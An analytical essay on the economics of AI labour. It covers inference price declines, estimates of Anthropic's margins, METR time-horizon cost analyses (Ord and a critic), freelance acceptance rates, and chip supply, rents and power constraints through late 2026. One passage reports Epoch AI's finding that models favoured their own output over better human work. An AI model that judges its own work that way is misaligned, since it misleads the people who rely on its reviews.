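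The available figures on margins suggest that subsidies do not explain the fall in prices. The Chinese business site Huxiu, in *我每月花5000元养AI，Anthropic拿走了80%毛利* (2026), reported estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. For sales by the token, it rose from −94% in 2024 to over 80% in 2026. By these estimates, Anthropic spent $194 in direct costs to earn $100 in 2024 and less than $20 in 2026. Anthropic was subsidising customers in 2024, but the subsidy disappeared while prices at fixed ability were falling, so its costs must have fallen even faster than its prices.

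These are outside estimates, and they predate the cuts of September 2026. They also exclude training costs, so a company can profit on every token by this measure and still lose billions. If developers had to pay for training out of current sales, they might well charge more for their newest models. Raising prices for older abilities would be harder, because anyone can keep running existing open-weight models. DeepSeek, one of the cheapest sellers, has an estimated margin of 70 to 80% on its V4 model, so even very low prices seem to cover the cost of serving.

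The objection is stronger for subscriptions. Parekh's *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Subscription Value Gap* reports that both companies have sold monthly plans for much less than the same use would cost by the token, and were trimming these subsidies before listing their shares. An employer who budgets for AI workers around a $200 plan could end up paying more than planned. This problem doesn't affect studies of price at fixed ability that use per-token prices, such as Gundlach and colleagues'.

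### Benchmarks and jobs

Another reader of Roodman and Bye's summary argued that a benchmark gives the price of "cognition", which is only part of what an employer pays for each accepted task. This is a better objection than the one about subsidies. Roodman and Bye concede that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for AI's market cost. Zhu found no clear fall in the buyer's cost per completed task, because reasoning models used more tokens as each token became cheaper.

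Zhu's result partly reflects customers who moved to models that generate longer reasoning, and they may have got better work for their money. An office content with last year's quality doesn't have to follow them, but it does have to check whether the cheap new model matches last year's expensive one on the claims it handles. Equal scores in chemistry are weak evidence of that, because a small model tuned for exams may reach the score and then fail at a routine letter to a customer.

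The required accuracy also matters. The 725-fold fall in price is for answering three questions in four correctly. Few employers would accept that accuracy from a clerk, and the price of 99% accuracy has to be tracked separately, from a later starting date. For most jobs, then, 13-fold a year is a reasonable estimate of how fast the compute cost is falling, but much too high for the total cost.

### How long until AI costs less than a person

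Suppose an AI can do a task, but the compute costs R times as much as a person. R is the cost ratio at the start. If the price falls f-fold each year, the ratio after t years is R / f^t. The AI's inference cost equals the human cost when this reaches 1, so that f^t = R, and taking logarithms gives

t = ln R / ln f

If prices fall 13-fold a year, an AI that starts at ten times the price of human labour will match it in about 11 months (ln 10 / ln 13, or 2.30/2.56 of a year). The table also includes the 4.7-fold yearly rate for older abilities and Zhu's revised market-wide rate of 1.7-fold.

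| Starting price, compared with a person | 13-fold a year | 4.7-fold a year | 1.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 5 months | 16 months |
| 10 times | 11 months | 18 months | 4.3 years |
| 100 times | 1.8 years | 3 years | 8.7 years |
| 1,000 times | 2.7 years | 4.5 years | 13 years |

The time until an AI becomes cheaper than a person depends on the logarithm of its starting price, so even a large error in that price has a limited effect, far smaller than that of choosing the wrong rate of decline. If someone assumes an AI costs ten times as much as a person when it costs a hundred times as much, their estimate will be 11 months too early at a 13-fold annual decline.

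A constant rate is also unrealistic for a new ability, because its price falls quickly at first and then more slowly. If the yearly rate of decline slows from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years, at a steady pace in logarithms, an ability that starts at ten times the human price matches it in about seven months, and one that starts at a hundred times matches it in about 16 months. Both waits are shorter than at a constant 13-fold rate, because most of the price drop comes early.

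The formula leaves out human review. If checking and correction take a fraction v of the time a person would need for the whole task, compute has to fall to 1 − v of the human cost, and the wait becomes

t = ln(R / (1 − v)) / ln f

If v is one third, as in the earlier one-hour example, the wait for AI that starts at ten times the human price is about 13 months instead of 11. If v is 0.9, the wait is almost 22 months.

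The formula also holds wages constant and assumes there are enough chips to meet demand at the going price. It leaves out set-up costs and the diffusion lag, so the result is the earliest date on which switching could save money, and most employers would switch later.

The calculation starts only once a model can do the task, and price trends don't predict when that will happen. For many office tasks, AI may be cheaper than a person as soon as it can do the work, as in the $60 office, where compute cost a fifteenth as much as a person.

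## What an hour's worth of work costs at the frontier of AI ability

Falling prices help employers most with work that AI could already do last year. The hardest work an agent can do requires one of the newest models, which may write so many tokens per task that the agent costs as much as a person or more. Two analyses of METR's test results reached opposite conclusions about whether this happens.

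### Ord's cost curves

METR's time horizons measure how long a task an agent can complete, in human working time, but not what it costs to run the agent. Ord tried to account for this cost in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* in December 2025. Over the seven years of METR's data, models had grown about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generated per task about 100,000-fold. Together, these increases imply that computation per task grew roughly 17-fold each year, before any savings from efficiency. If costs grew faster than time horizons, the best agents would become like Formula 1 cars, showing what is possible without being practical to use.

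Ord's measure is the "hourly" cost:

hourly cost = C / H(C)

Here C is the budget for each task, and H(C) is the 50% time horizon the agent reaches with that budget. H(C) is in hours of human work, which the agent may finish in minutes.

METR had published a chart of time horizon against spending for GPT-5 and several other models. The human line on it is nearly straight, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The agents' curves rise and then flatten. Ord marked two points on each curve:

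- The sweet spot is the budget with the lowest hourly cost. At that point, spending 1% more lengthens the horizon by 1%.
- The saturation point is where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. The exact figure is arbitrary, but the point is close to what METR's headline results measure, because METR lets agents keep spending until they stop improving.

| Worker | Point on the cost curve | Cost per hour of human work |
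|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | Cheapest point | $120 |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Two-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | 1.5-hour tasks, its full horizon | $350 |

The GPT-5 figures imply a budget of about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, which is 24 times the money for a task less than three times as long. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and expected practical use of agents to fall further behind METR's trend.

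The chart covered only a few models, and the expensive ones came from OpenAI. METR had estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from the price of o1, an older and particularly expensive model. Ord warned that the true costs could be several times lower, so the comparison with human pay was unreliable at the top of the curves.

### A spending limit is higher than most bills

In 2026 a critic of Ord checked METR's records of individual runs and found a larger problem. The budget in METR's chart is the most an agent may spend on any one task, and most successful runs cost far less, so dividing the budget by the time horizon doesn't give the cost of a typical task at that horizon.

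The budget has to be high because of how METR calculates the horizon. METR fits one curve to an agent's results on tasks of all lengths, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% success. Successes on four-hour tasks can raise that length to 1.6 hours, so reaching a 1.6-hour horizon may require a budget big enough for four-hour tasks.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent typically spends $2 on a 90-minute task and $40 on a four-hour one, and needs a $40 spending limit to reach a horizon of 1.6 hours. Ord's method gives an hourly cost of $25 ($40 divided by 1.6). But per hour of human work, the agent spends about $1.30 on the 90-minute tasks and only $10 on the four-hour ones.

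In METR's records, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, less than 1% of what a $120-an-hour engineer would charge for 90 minutes. GPT-5 needed a spending limit of more than $10 to reach a time horizon in that range. Across models, the critic found that dividing budgets by horizons overstated the median cost by a factor of 9 to 64. Because the error varies so much between models, the method is also a poor guide to whether costs are rising.

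Ord's curves show how high a manager has to set the spending limit for an agent to complete the longest tasks it can. But completing those tasks replaces a lot of human work. If GPT-5 finishes a task for $40 that would take an engineer four hours, it replaces $480 of labour.

### Three per cent of the human cost

The critic then measured the ratio of inference cost to human cost directly, using each model's successes on tasks about 0.8 to 1.3 times as long as its 50% time horizon. The median ratio was roughly 3% for recent frontier models and showed no upward trend as time horizons grew from minutes to hours.

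The second test was whether progress would slow if employers refused to pay much. The critic calculated an "affordable" time horizon, which is the longest task for which

P(success) × P(cost within the limit, given success) ≥ 50%

The cost limits ranged from a quarter of the human cost down to a thirty-second, which is $3.75 for each hour of work by an engineer paid $120 an hour. The horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months under any of these limits or none. When the required success rate was 80% instead of 50%, it doubled every 2.8 to 3.1 months. The tightest limits ruled out some models, but enough others met them for the trend to continue.

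The weakest part of this analysis is its reliance on successes. Among tasks of the same length, an agent may succeed mainly on the cheap ones and fail on the others after spending much more. Suppose it tries ten two-hour tasks that a person would do for $240 each. It completes five for $7 each, about 3% of the human cost, and fails the other five after spending up to the limit.

| Spending limit per attempt | Cost per success, including failures | Share of the human cost |
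|---|---|---|
| $240 | $247 | 103% |
| $24 | $31 | 13% |
| $8 | $15 | 6% |

The same agent can cost slightly more than a person or far less, depending on when the employer stops it. A tight spending limit works here because every successful run is cheap, but it would lose successes if some of them needed $50. When the critic repeated the measurement with failed runs included, the median cost rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but hardly changed for most other models, so leaving out failed runs probably did not hide a general rise in costs.

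The price estimates are also rough. For most runs, the data included only a total token count, so the critic multiplied that count by the average of the model's input and output prices. This may overstate what a careful buyer would pay, because agents usually read much more than they write and providers discount text they have already processed. METR also ran different models with different supporting software, which makes the models' costs harder to compare.

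For the kind of work METR tests, the critic has the better argument. Compute costs much less than human labour for tasks of the length these agents can handle, and there is no good evidence that the gap is closing. Ord's warning still applies in a narrower sense, since a result obtained with an almost unlimited budget may not be worth its cost. But the critic's conclusion that automation should arrive at roughly the time METR's trend predicts doesn't follow, because the 3% figure excludes human review and comes from tasks that a computer can grade.

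### Longer horizons in 2026

The tasks behind both analyses are tidier than most jobs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people who set the human times were skilled and averaged about five years' experience, but they had little background on each task, like a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knows the project would often be quicker. If they needed a quarter of the time, a 3% cost ratio would become 12%.

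The human times also contain some error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same error would turn a cost ratio of 3% into anything from about 1.3% to 7%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the trend.

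Doubling the horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon with little improvement, but going from 30 minutes to five hours was much harder.

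By early 2026, agents were becoming too capable for METR's tests to measure reliably. In January, when the leading model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted that the best would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached an estimated 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. In May, METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks.

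METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, about tenfold a year, the best agents would be near the top of Cotra's range before the end of the year.

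An engineer paid $120 an hour costs $4,800 for a 40-hour task. If the agent still cost 3% as much, it would do the task for $144. But the critic measured that ratio on tasks lasting minutes to hours, and it may be higher for week-long tasks. Even at 30%, the agent would cost $1,440, which leaves $3,360 for human review before the total matches the cost of the engineer.

Agents seem to manage much shorter tasks on the job than their benchmark scores imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with an extrapolation of METR's chart based on models' general benchmark scores. The extrapolation put the best 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September. Naam's ratios imply a horizon of only about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. With the same models on both sides of the comparison, the gap was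 still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

A 12-minute horizon adds a lot to the cost of using an agent. Suppose an engineer paid $120 an hour splits an eight-hour job into 40 pieces of 12 minutes and checks each one. Checking costs $20 for every hour of work replaced if each check takes two minutes, and $50 if it takes five. Inference at 3% of the engineer's pay would cost $3.60, so a large error in the inference estimate would matter less than a few extra minutes on each check.

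Naam's comparison probably exaggerates the gap. METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, and some of the tasks staff give to AI may be impossible, which would lower its success rate even though a person would fail at them too. Naam also had very little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. Still, METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their success rate drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

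### Why AI bills rise as prices fall

Many companies are spending more on AI even though Roodman found a 13-fold yearly fall in the price of a fixed level of ability. A company's bill depends on three things:

bill = number of tasks × tokens per task × price per token

If the price per token halves, but staff give agents four times as many tasks and each task takes five times as many tokens, the bill rises tenfold. Last year's work may now cost far less, but the company isn't buying the same work. It may also have moved to a newer model whose tokens cost more.

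Longer tasks alone can greatly increase spending per task. If an agent's horizon grows tenfold in a year while its cost stays at 3% of the human cost, a company that always gives it the longest tasks it can handle will pay ten times as much per task. Ord and the critic could therefore both see spending per task rise and still disagree about whether AI was becoming less competitive.

Cheaper AI also makes new uses worthwhile. CatalystNeuro estimates that a given level of AI ability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier, but expects total spending to rise anyway. This is the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase coal use. If a company responds to a 13-fold price fall by using 26 times as much AI, its bill doubles. Nobody might have paid a person to do much of the extra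 work, so the bill is a poor measure of how much labour AI has replaced.

AI companies themselves have some of the largest bills. *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* (Tunguz, 2026), a venture capitalist's analysis of figures published by OpenAI, reports inference spending of up to $2.5 million a year per researcher, or $10,000 a day over 250 working days. An engineer at $120 an hour costs $240,000 for a 2,000-hour year, so $2.5 million would pay for about ten. OpenAI's researchers earn much more than that engineer, but a team spending at this rate would still pay more for compute than for staff unless its members cost over $2.5 million each.

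An inference bill can exceed payroll even if AI costs less than people for the same work, because the agents may be doing far more work than the staff could. But the size of the bill casts doubt on whether the 3% ratio holds outside METR's tests. At that ratio, $2.5 million of inference would replace about $83 million of human labour, or nearly 350 engineers for each researcher, which is hard to believe.

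OpenAI's research staff logged 3.14 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human shift in mid-August. Tunguz suggests this threefold gain may simply come from machines working around the clock while people work eight hours. The figure appears to count agents' running time, so it doesn't measure how long people would have needed for the same work. It also covers the whole research staff, while $2.5 million is the upper end of spending. Even so, a gap this large suggests that much of the compute goes to failed attempts, several tries at the same problem, or experiments nobody would have hired a person to run.

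Companies may be right to pay for such work when speed matters. If ten agents try ten approaches to a problem overnight and nine fail, the researcher has wasted most of the money but may have saved a week. An insurance office has less to gain from finishing a routine claim overnight, so it would want a much lower cost per accepted result.

### Work that is cheap but not good enough

A low price per attempt helps little if the employer rejects most of the results, but acceptance rates are rising quickly. The best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, the test based on freelance projects, when Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 41.3%, and Anthropic puts both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21%.

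Suppose a client would pay a freelancer $200 for a project. The client can first let an agent try for $10 in compute and $20 worth of checking, and hire the freelancer if the result isn't good enough. If the agent's work is acceptable with probability q, the average cost is

$10 + $20 + (1 − q) × $200

| Share of acceptable results | Average cost | Average cost with free compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (best agent, October 2025) | $225 | $215 |
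| 21% (Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra) | $188 | $178 |
| 41.3% (Fable 5.2) | $147 | $137 |

With the best agent of 2025, the client would have spent less by hiring the freelancer directly, even if compute had been free. Fable 5.2 cuts the average cost by about a quarter, and most of the remaining cost is the freelancer's fee for projects the agent got wrong. Free compute would save another $10, while raising the share of acceptable results from 41% to 60% would save about $37. These dollar figures are invented. A client who can tell in advance which projects suit an agent would save more.

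Epoch AI found a similar limit when it tried six models on its own work and none met its standard for employees. Epoch graded the work by hand, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. An employer who chose the cheaper of two models with equal benchmark scores could therefore pay more for corrections.

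In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so Epoch could not safely have used them to check each other's reports.

METR found the same weakness on tasks that call for judgement in its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. When no result is acceptable, the cost per accepted task is infinite at any price per token. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

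In mathematics and coding, a model can learn from millions of automatically graded attempts. That method is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. The quality gap may therefore last longer in such work than in programming. But many jobs contain both kinds of task. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level when Epoch asked them to analyse a data centre, so employers already have reason to compare prices for work like that.

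## How many AI workers the available hardware can run

If an agent can do an engineer's task for 3% of the engineer's pay, firms have good reason to run thousands of agents. But each agent takes up part of a chip, and the world can build only a limited number of chips a year. Today's price per task applies to adding one more agent when a chip is free to run it. If firms wanted ten million more agents, each might cost far more, or there might not be enough chips to run them.

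### From chips to working hours

The amount of labour that the hardware can supply, counted in full-time employees, is

W = C × s × a × (h / 40)

- C is the number of chips in service.
- s is the share of them that run agents, while the rest train new models or do other work.
- a is the number of agents that one chip runs at the same time.
- h is the number of hours each agent runs per week, compared with 40 for a full-time employee.

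An agent that never stops runs for 168 hours a week, as many hours as 4.2 employees work at 40 hours each. If half of 30 million chips were free for this work and each ran three agents, they would run 45 million agents, which would work as many hours as 189 million employees. If only a fifth of the chips were free, the agents would work as many hours as about 76 million employees.

In October 2026 Li and Bye estimated how many agents could run on the chips produced from 2025 to the end of 2027. They started from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted beside the processor in an AI chip, because a shortage of it limits chip production. They converted those shipments into an equivalent number of Nvidia GB300 chips and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run.

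Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that the available chips could run 30 to 170 million agents at once with the most capable models. These agents would work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. If all the agents used Claude Fable 5, the chips could run 30 to 60 million. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion employees.

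These figures count hours and leave out speed and quality. They are also based on all the new chips running agents around the clock. Developers need many chips for training and research, and Epoch AI thinks frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. If half the chips ran agents, the range for top models would be 70 to 350 million employees. If a fifth did, it would be 28 to 140 million. Agents also sit idle when nobody has work for them, which is more likely at night.

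Li and Bye estimate that if 20% of the compute served paying customers at current prices per token, AI companies would take in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Dividing that revenue among a fifth of the agents gives roughly $50 for each hour an agent runs using the low estimates, and $18 using the high ones. That is close to what many office workers cost per hour, so a top model is much cheaper than a person only if it works much faster, as agents did in METR's tests.

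### What determines the number of agents per chip

Switching to a different model changes Epoch's result by a factor of 11 to 63, more than any plausible change in the share of chips or the hours run. This is because of how a chip produces text, which Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) illustrates with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips.

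To produce one token, the rack has to read all the model's weights from memory. They take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack can move 576,000 gigabytes a second, so one reading takes about 0.87 milliseconds. But a single reading can serve many users, each of whom gets one token from it. Suppose B users each send 8,000 tokens and want 1,000 back. The time the rack needs, in milliseconds, is the larger of

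868 + 0.5B (moving data) and 1.5B (arithmetic)

The 868 is the time, in milliseconds, to read the weights a thousand times, which all the users share. The 0.5B is the time to read the stored text of all B users. With one user, an answer would take 0.87 seconds and the rack would produce about 1,150 tokens a second. With 869 users, answers would take 1.3 seconds and the rack would produce about 670,000 tokens a second. Beyond 869 users, arithmetic is the limit, so adding users makes everyone wait longer without increasing the rack's output.

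Real systems do worse than this. When Epoch AI calibrated a fuller version of the model against actual tests, its estimate of the rack's output dropped by more than a third. It then applied the lower estimate to the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. The table's last two columns divide the output by 35 tokens a second for each agent, about the slowest speed Epoch AI considered acceptable.

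| Tokens in and out per request | Output tokens per second | Agents | Agents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 20 billion | 570 million | 170 |
| 25,000 in, 1,000 out | 6 billion | 170 million | 50 |
| 128,000 in, 1,000 out | 500 million | 14 million | 4 |

Making the input 16 times longer cuts the number of agents about fortyfold. An agent's input grows with every step, so long tasks need far more hardware. The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, because Epoch AI treated every request as new. SemiAnalysis points out that most of the input in long sessions can be cached text, which saves arithmetic but takes up memory.

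Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a more direct test that replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, a GB300 chip ran 57.5 agents and the older H200 only 1.4. At 57.5 agents per chip, the 1.9 billion agents in Epoch's estimate would need about 33 million chips. With the top models, each of the same chips would run only one to five agents.

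The number of copies also depends on how fast each one has to run. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking at 50 times human speed. Together they would do as much thinking as 50 million copies at human speed, which is the number to compare with the 170 million agents.

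### Why inference capacity is growing faster than compute

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compares 4.6-fold growth in the world's capacity to run agents with 2.6-fold growth in compute, measured only as arithmetic speed at a precision of eight bits per number. Li (2026) describes the index used for agent capacity, which also counts memory and the links between chips, in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*.

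The formula for the rack shows why the two can differ. With 100 users, moving data takes 918 milliseconds and arithmetic takes 150, so doubling the speed of memory would double the output, but doubling the speed of arithmetic would not change it. If a new generation of chips improves memory and links more than arithmetic, as recent ones have, each unit of compute can run more agents. Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives a gain of about 1.8 times in a year from this source, and the rest came from having more compute.

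Nvidia expects a much larger jump from its next systems. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports company measurements in which Vera Rubin racks delivered up to 30 times the output of GB300 racks per megawatt when running coding agents. The 30-fold figure probably reflects the most favourable settings, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in the result. Even a much smaller gain would make Epoch's agent estimate too low, because it treats all chips through 2027 as GB300s.

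Demand has been growing faster than supply. Google's token traffic and one estimate of worldwide traffic both grew about tenfold in a year, while Epoch AI projected in May that supply would grow 3.4-fold a year. Token counts are only a rough guide to demand for chips because they mix small models with large ones. Epoch AI therefore also estimated that if all the software engineers who use AI daily used as much as staff at Meta or Apple, who are among the heaviest users, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. All the GB200 and GB300 chips of late 2025 could supply 500 million a second with the longest inputs.

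### What happens when there are too few chips

When an AI agent earns more than it costs to run, its owner has a reason to run another. Other firms run more agents too, and because chip factories take a long time to build, they bid against each other for the existing chips. Chip rental prices rise until the least valuable uses are no longer profitable.

In the earlier one-hour example, the $60 office could spend up to $40 on compute per accepted task and the $6 office up to $4. An office that pays $20 an hour could spend about $13. If a chip runs two agents and each produces one accepted result an hour, the offices could pay up to $80, $8 and about $27 respectively to rent a chip for an hour. Suppose also that AI companies would pay $200 an hour to use a chip for research, and that owners can supply one for $2 an hour.

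| Buyer | Highest rent per hour | Chips wanted this year | Chips wanted next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | $200 | 1 million | 5 million |
| $60 offices | $80 | 2 million | 10 million |
| $20 offices | $27 | 3 million | 8 million |
| $6 offices | $8 | 3 million | 6 million |
| Total wanted | | 9 million | 29 million |
| Chips available | | 10 million | 20 million |

This year there are chips to spare, so competition between owners keeps the rent near $2 and every office can use agents. Next year there are twice as many chips, but research and the $60 offices take 15 million of them. The $20 offices want eight million and compete for the remaining five million, which drives the rent to about $27. The compute for one task at the $6 offices rises from $1 to $13, so they go back to using people.

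So AI workers can become cheaper than an employer's human staff and then more expensive again, even if wages and the quality of the AI stay the same. At a rent of $27, the $6 office would need the chip to run 6.7 agents instead of two for AI to become the cheaper option again, a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues found that better algorithms brought a 3.2-fold yearly gain for science questions. At that rate, the office would wait about a year if the rent held steady. If demand from better-paying users pushed rents up as fast as algorithms improved, low-wage offices would have to wait until that demand slowed.

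Real buyers are spread more evenly, and an office could choose a smaller model. Buyers bid for the whole chip, so one who uses it to run fifty cheap agents that earn $2 an hour each can outbid one who uses it to run a single highly capable agent that earns $90. Epoch AI expects a shortage to work roughly this way, with the largest models going to uses such as coding and everyday users moving to smaller ones. Low-wage work that needs a top model is the most exposed to a shortage.

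### Chip rents since 2024

Rental prices show when chips were scarce. The price of renting an H100, a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, had dropped from $8 an hour to about $3 by December 2025. In *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, Crosley (2025) attributed the drop to the entry of more than 300 providers into the market. Prices rose again in 2026.

| Chip and kind of price | Earlier price per hour | Later price per hour |
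|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year rental | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) |
| B200, short-term rental | $2.31 (early March 2026) | $4.95 (six weeks later) |
| H100, Lambda's list price | $2.99 (2025) | $3.99 (October 2026) |
| H100, Amazon's prepaid blocks | $5.19 (August 2026) | $5.97 (October 2026) |

The one-year rates come from The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*, which also reported that on-demand capacity had sold out. Tunguz reported the jump for the B200, a newer chip, and IntuitionLabs reported the autumn list prices. Computer hardware normally gets cheaper as it ages, so a 40% rise in five months for an ageing chip is strong evidence of a shortage. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributed the shortage largely to coding agents, along with open-weight models and newly funded AI companies.

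Buyers have bid up rental prices most for the newest chips. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) found that the median price for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and the median for older chips fell. Some of the increase for new chips may come from more expensive models joining the group, but newer chips are also worth much more to anyone running agents. At $5.45 an hour and 57.5 agents per chip, a GB300 would cost about $0.10 per agent-hour, while an H200 at $1.60 an hour and 1.4 agents would cost $1.14.

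The price of a fixed level of ability could keep falling while chip rents rose because the number of agents per chip grew faster than the rent. Chip scarcity also seems not to have made AI too expensive for the low-wage work a cheap model can do, since even a fivefold rise in rents would raise the cost of such an agent to only about 50 cents an hour.

Developers of the top models feel the shortage more. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of its revenue, up from 48% the quarter before, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). The total included $5 billion in short-term commitments at prices well above those of Anthropic's multi-year contracts, evidently because the company wanted chips immediately.

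### Memory, packaging, power and money

High rents encourage more production, but each part of the supply chain takes time to expand. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They also found signs of a further slowdown, but it was not statistically significant and could be a lull between generations of chips.

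Li and Bye based their estimate on the limit set by memory. Makers produce memory in stacks of thin layers, and new production lines take years to build. The stacks then have to go onto a common base with the processor, a step called advanced packaging that needs separate, specialised plants. A chip company that has enough processors but too little memory or packaging can't ship more chips. A design that runs more agents with the same memory therefore increases the number of AI workers without requiring a new factory.

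Chips also need electricity. The Decoder reported in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* that the chips in service in early 2026, equal to more than 15 million H100s, needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. In the Artificial Analysis test, GB300 systems ran 61,400 agents per megawatt. At that rate, 1.9 billion agents would need about 31 gigawatts. Chips can arrive long before the local grid can connect the building, so Li and Bye warn that construction and other delays could postpone the new hardware's start.

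Getting permission to build data centres is also a growing problem. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States. *Data centers reach the ballot in ten governor races* (Linford, 2026) cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that 13 states will host 70% of the American data-centre capacity planned for 2028. Ten of those states elected governors in November 2026, and nine candidates wanted to pause new data centres. A pause in a few states could move projects elsewhere, but each new site may have to wait for its own grid connection.

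Finance may be the hardest limit to raise much further. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that speeding up the growth of compute would take dramatic changes in the economy. Individual developers can still grow faster than world compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. Since world compute grew only 2.6-fold, companies whose spending grows this quickly must be taking chips from other users, paying more for them, or both.

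Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic Commits $895BN. Quarterly Revenue* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for compute. It reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and a net loss of $23 billion. The commitments equal about 13 years of sales at that rate. Anthropic will pay them over many years, and its sales are growing fast, but it needs that growth to continue.

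### If there are more agents than work

Chip buyers could also have ordered too much. Li and Bye calculate that if the revenue of the leading developers keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach an annual rate of about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. They estimate that the hardware could earn 2.6 to 5.3 times as much. Either demand will have to grow faster, or companies will have to cut prices, use more of the chips for research, or leave some idle.

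Duane McMullen, a reader of their estimate, objected that it used current prices even though the price of AI has been halving every quarter. Five more halvings would cut the estimated $2.6 to $5.3 trillion to between $80 and $165 billion, which is about what Anthropic and OpenAI already earn together, or a little more. That understates what the chip owners would earn, since the halving applies to a fixed level of ability and developers will use much of the new hardware to sell better models. But it shows that the number of agents is a poor predictor of what they will earn.

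Anthropic's recent revenue growth is close to the rate that would keep the supply of AI agents in balance with demand. Its quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, which compounds to about 4.7-fold a year, almost exactly the rate at which agent capacity grew. If revenue growth slowed further while capacity kept growing at that pace, and the chips had no other use, that would suggest a coming glut. Chip rents were still rising in October, so as of late 2026 the evidence favours a shortage.

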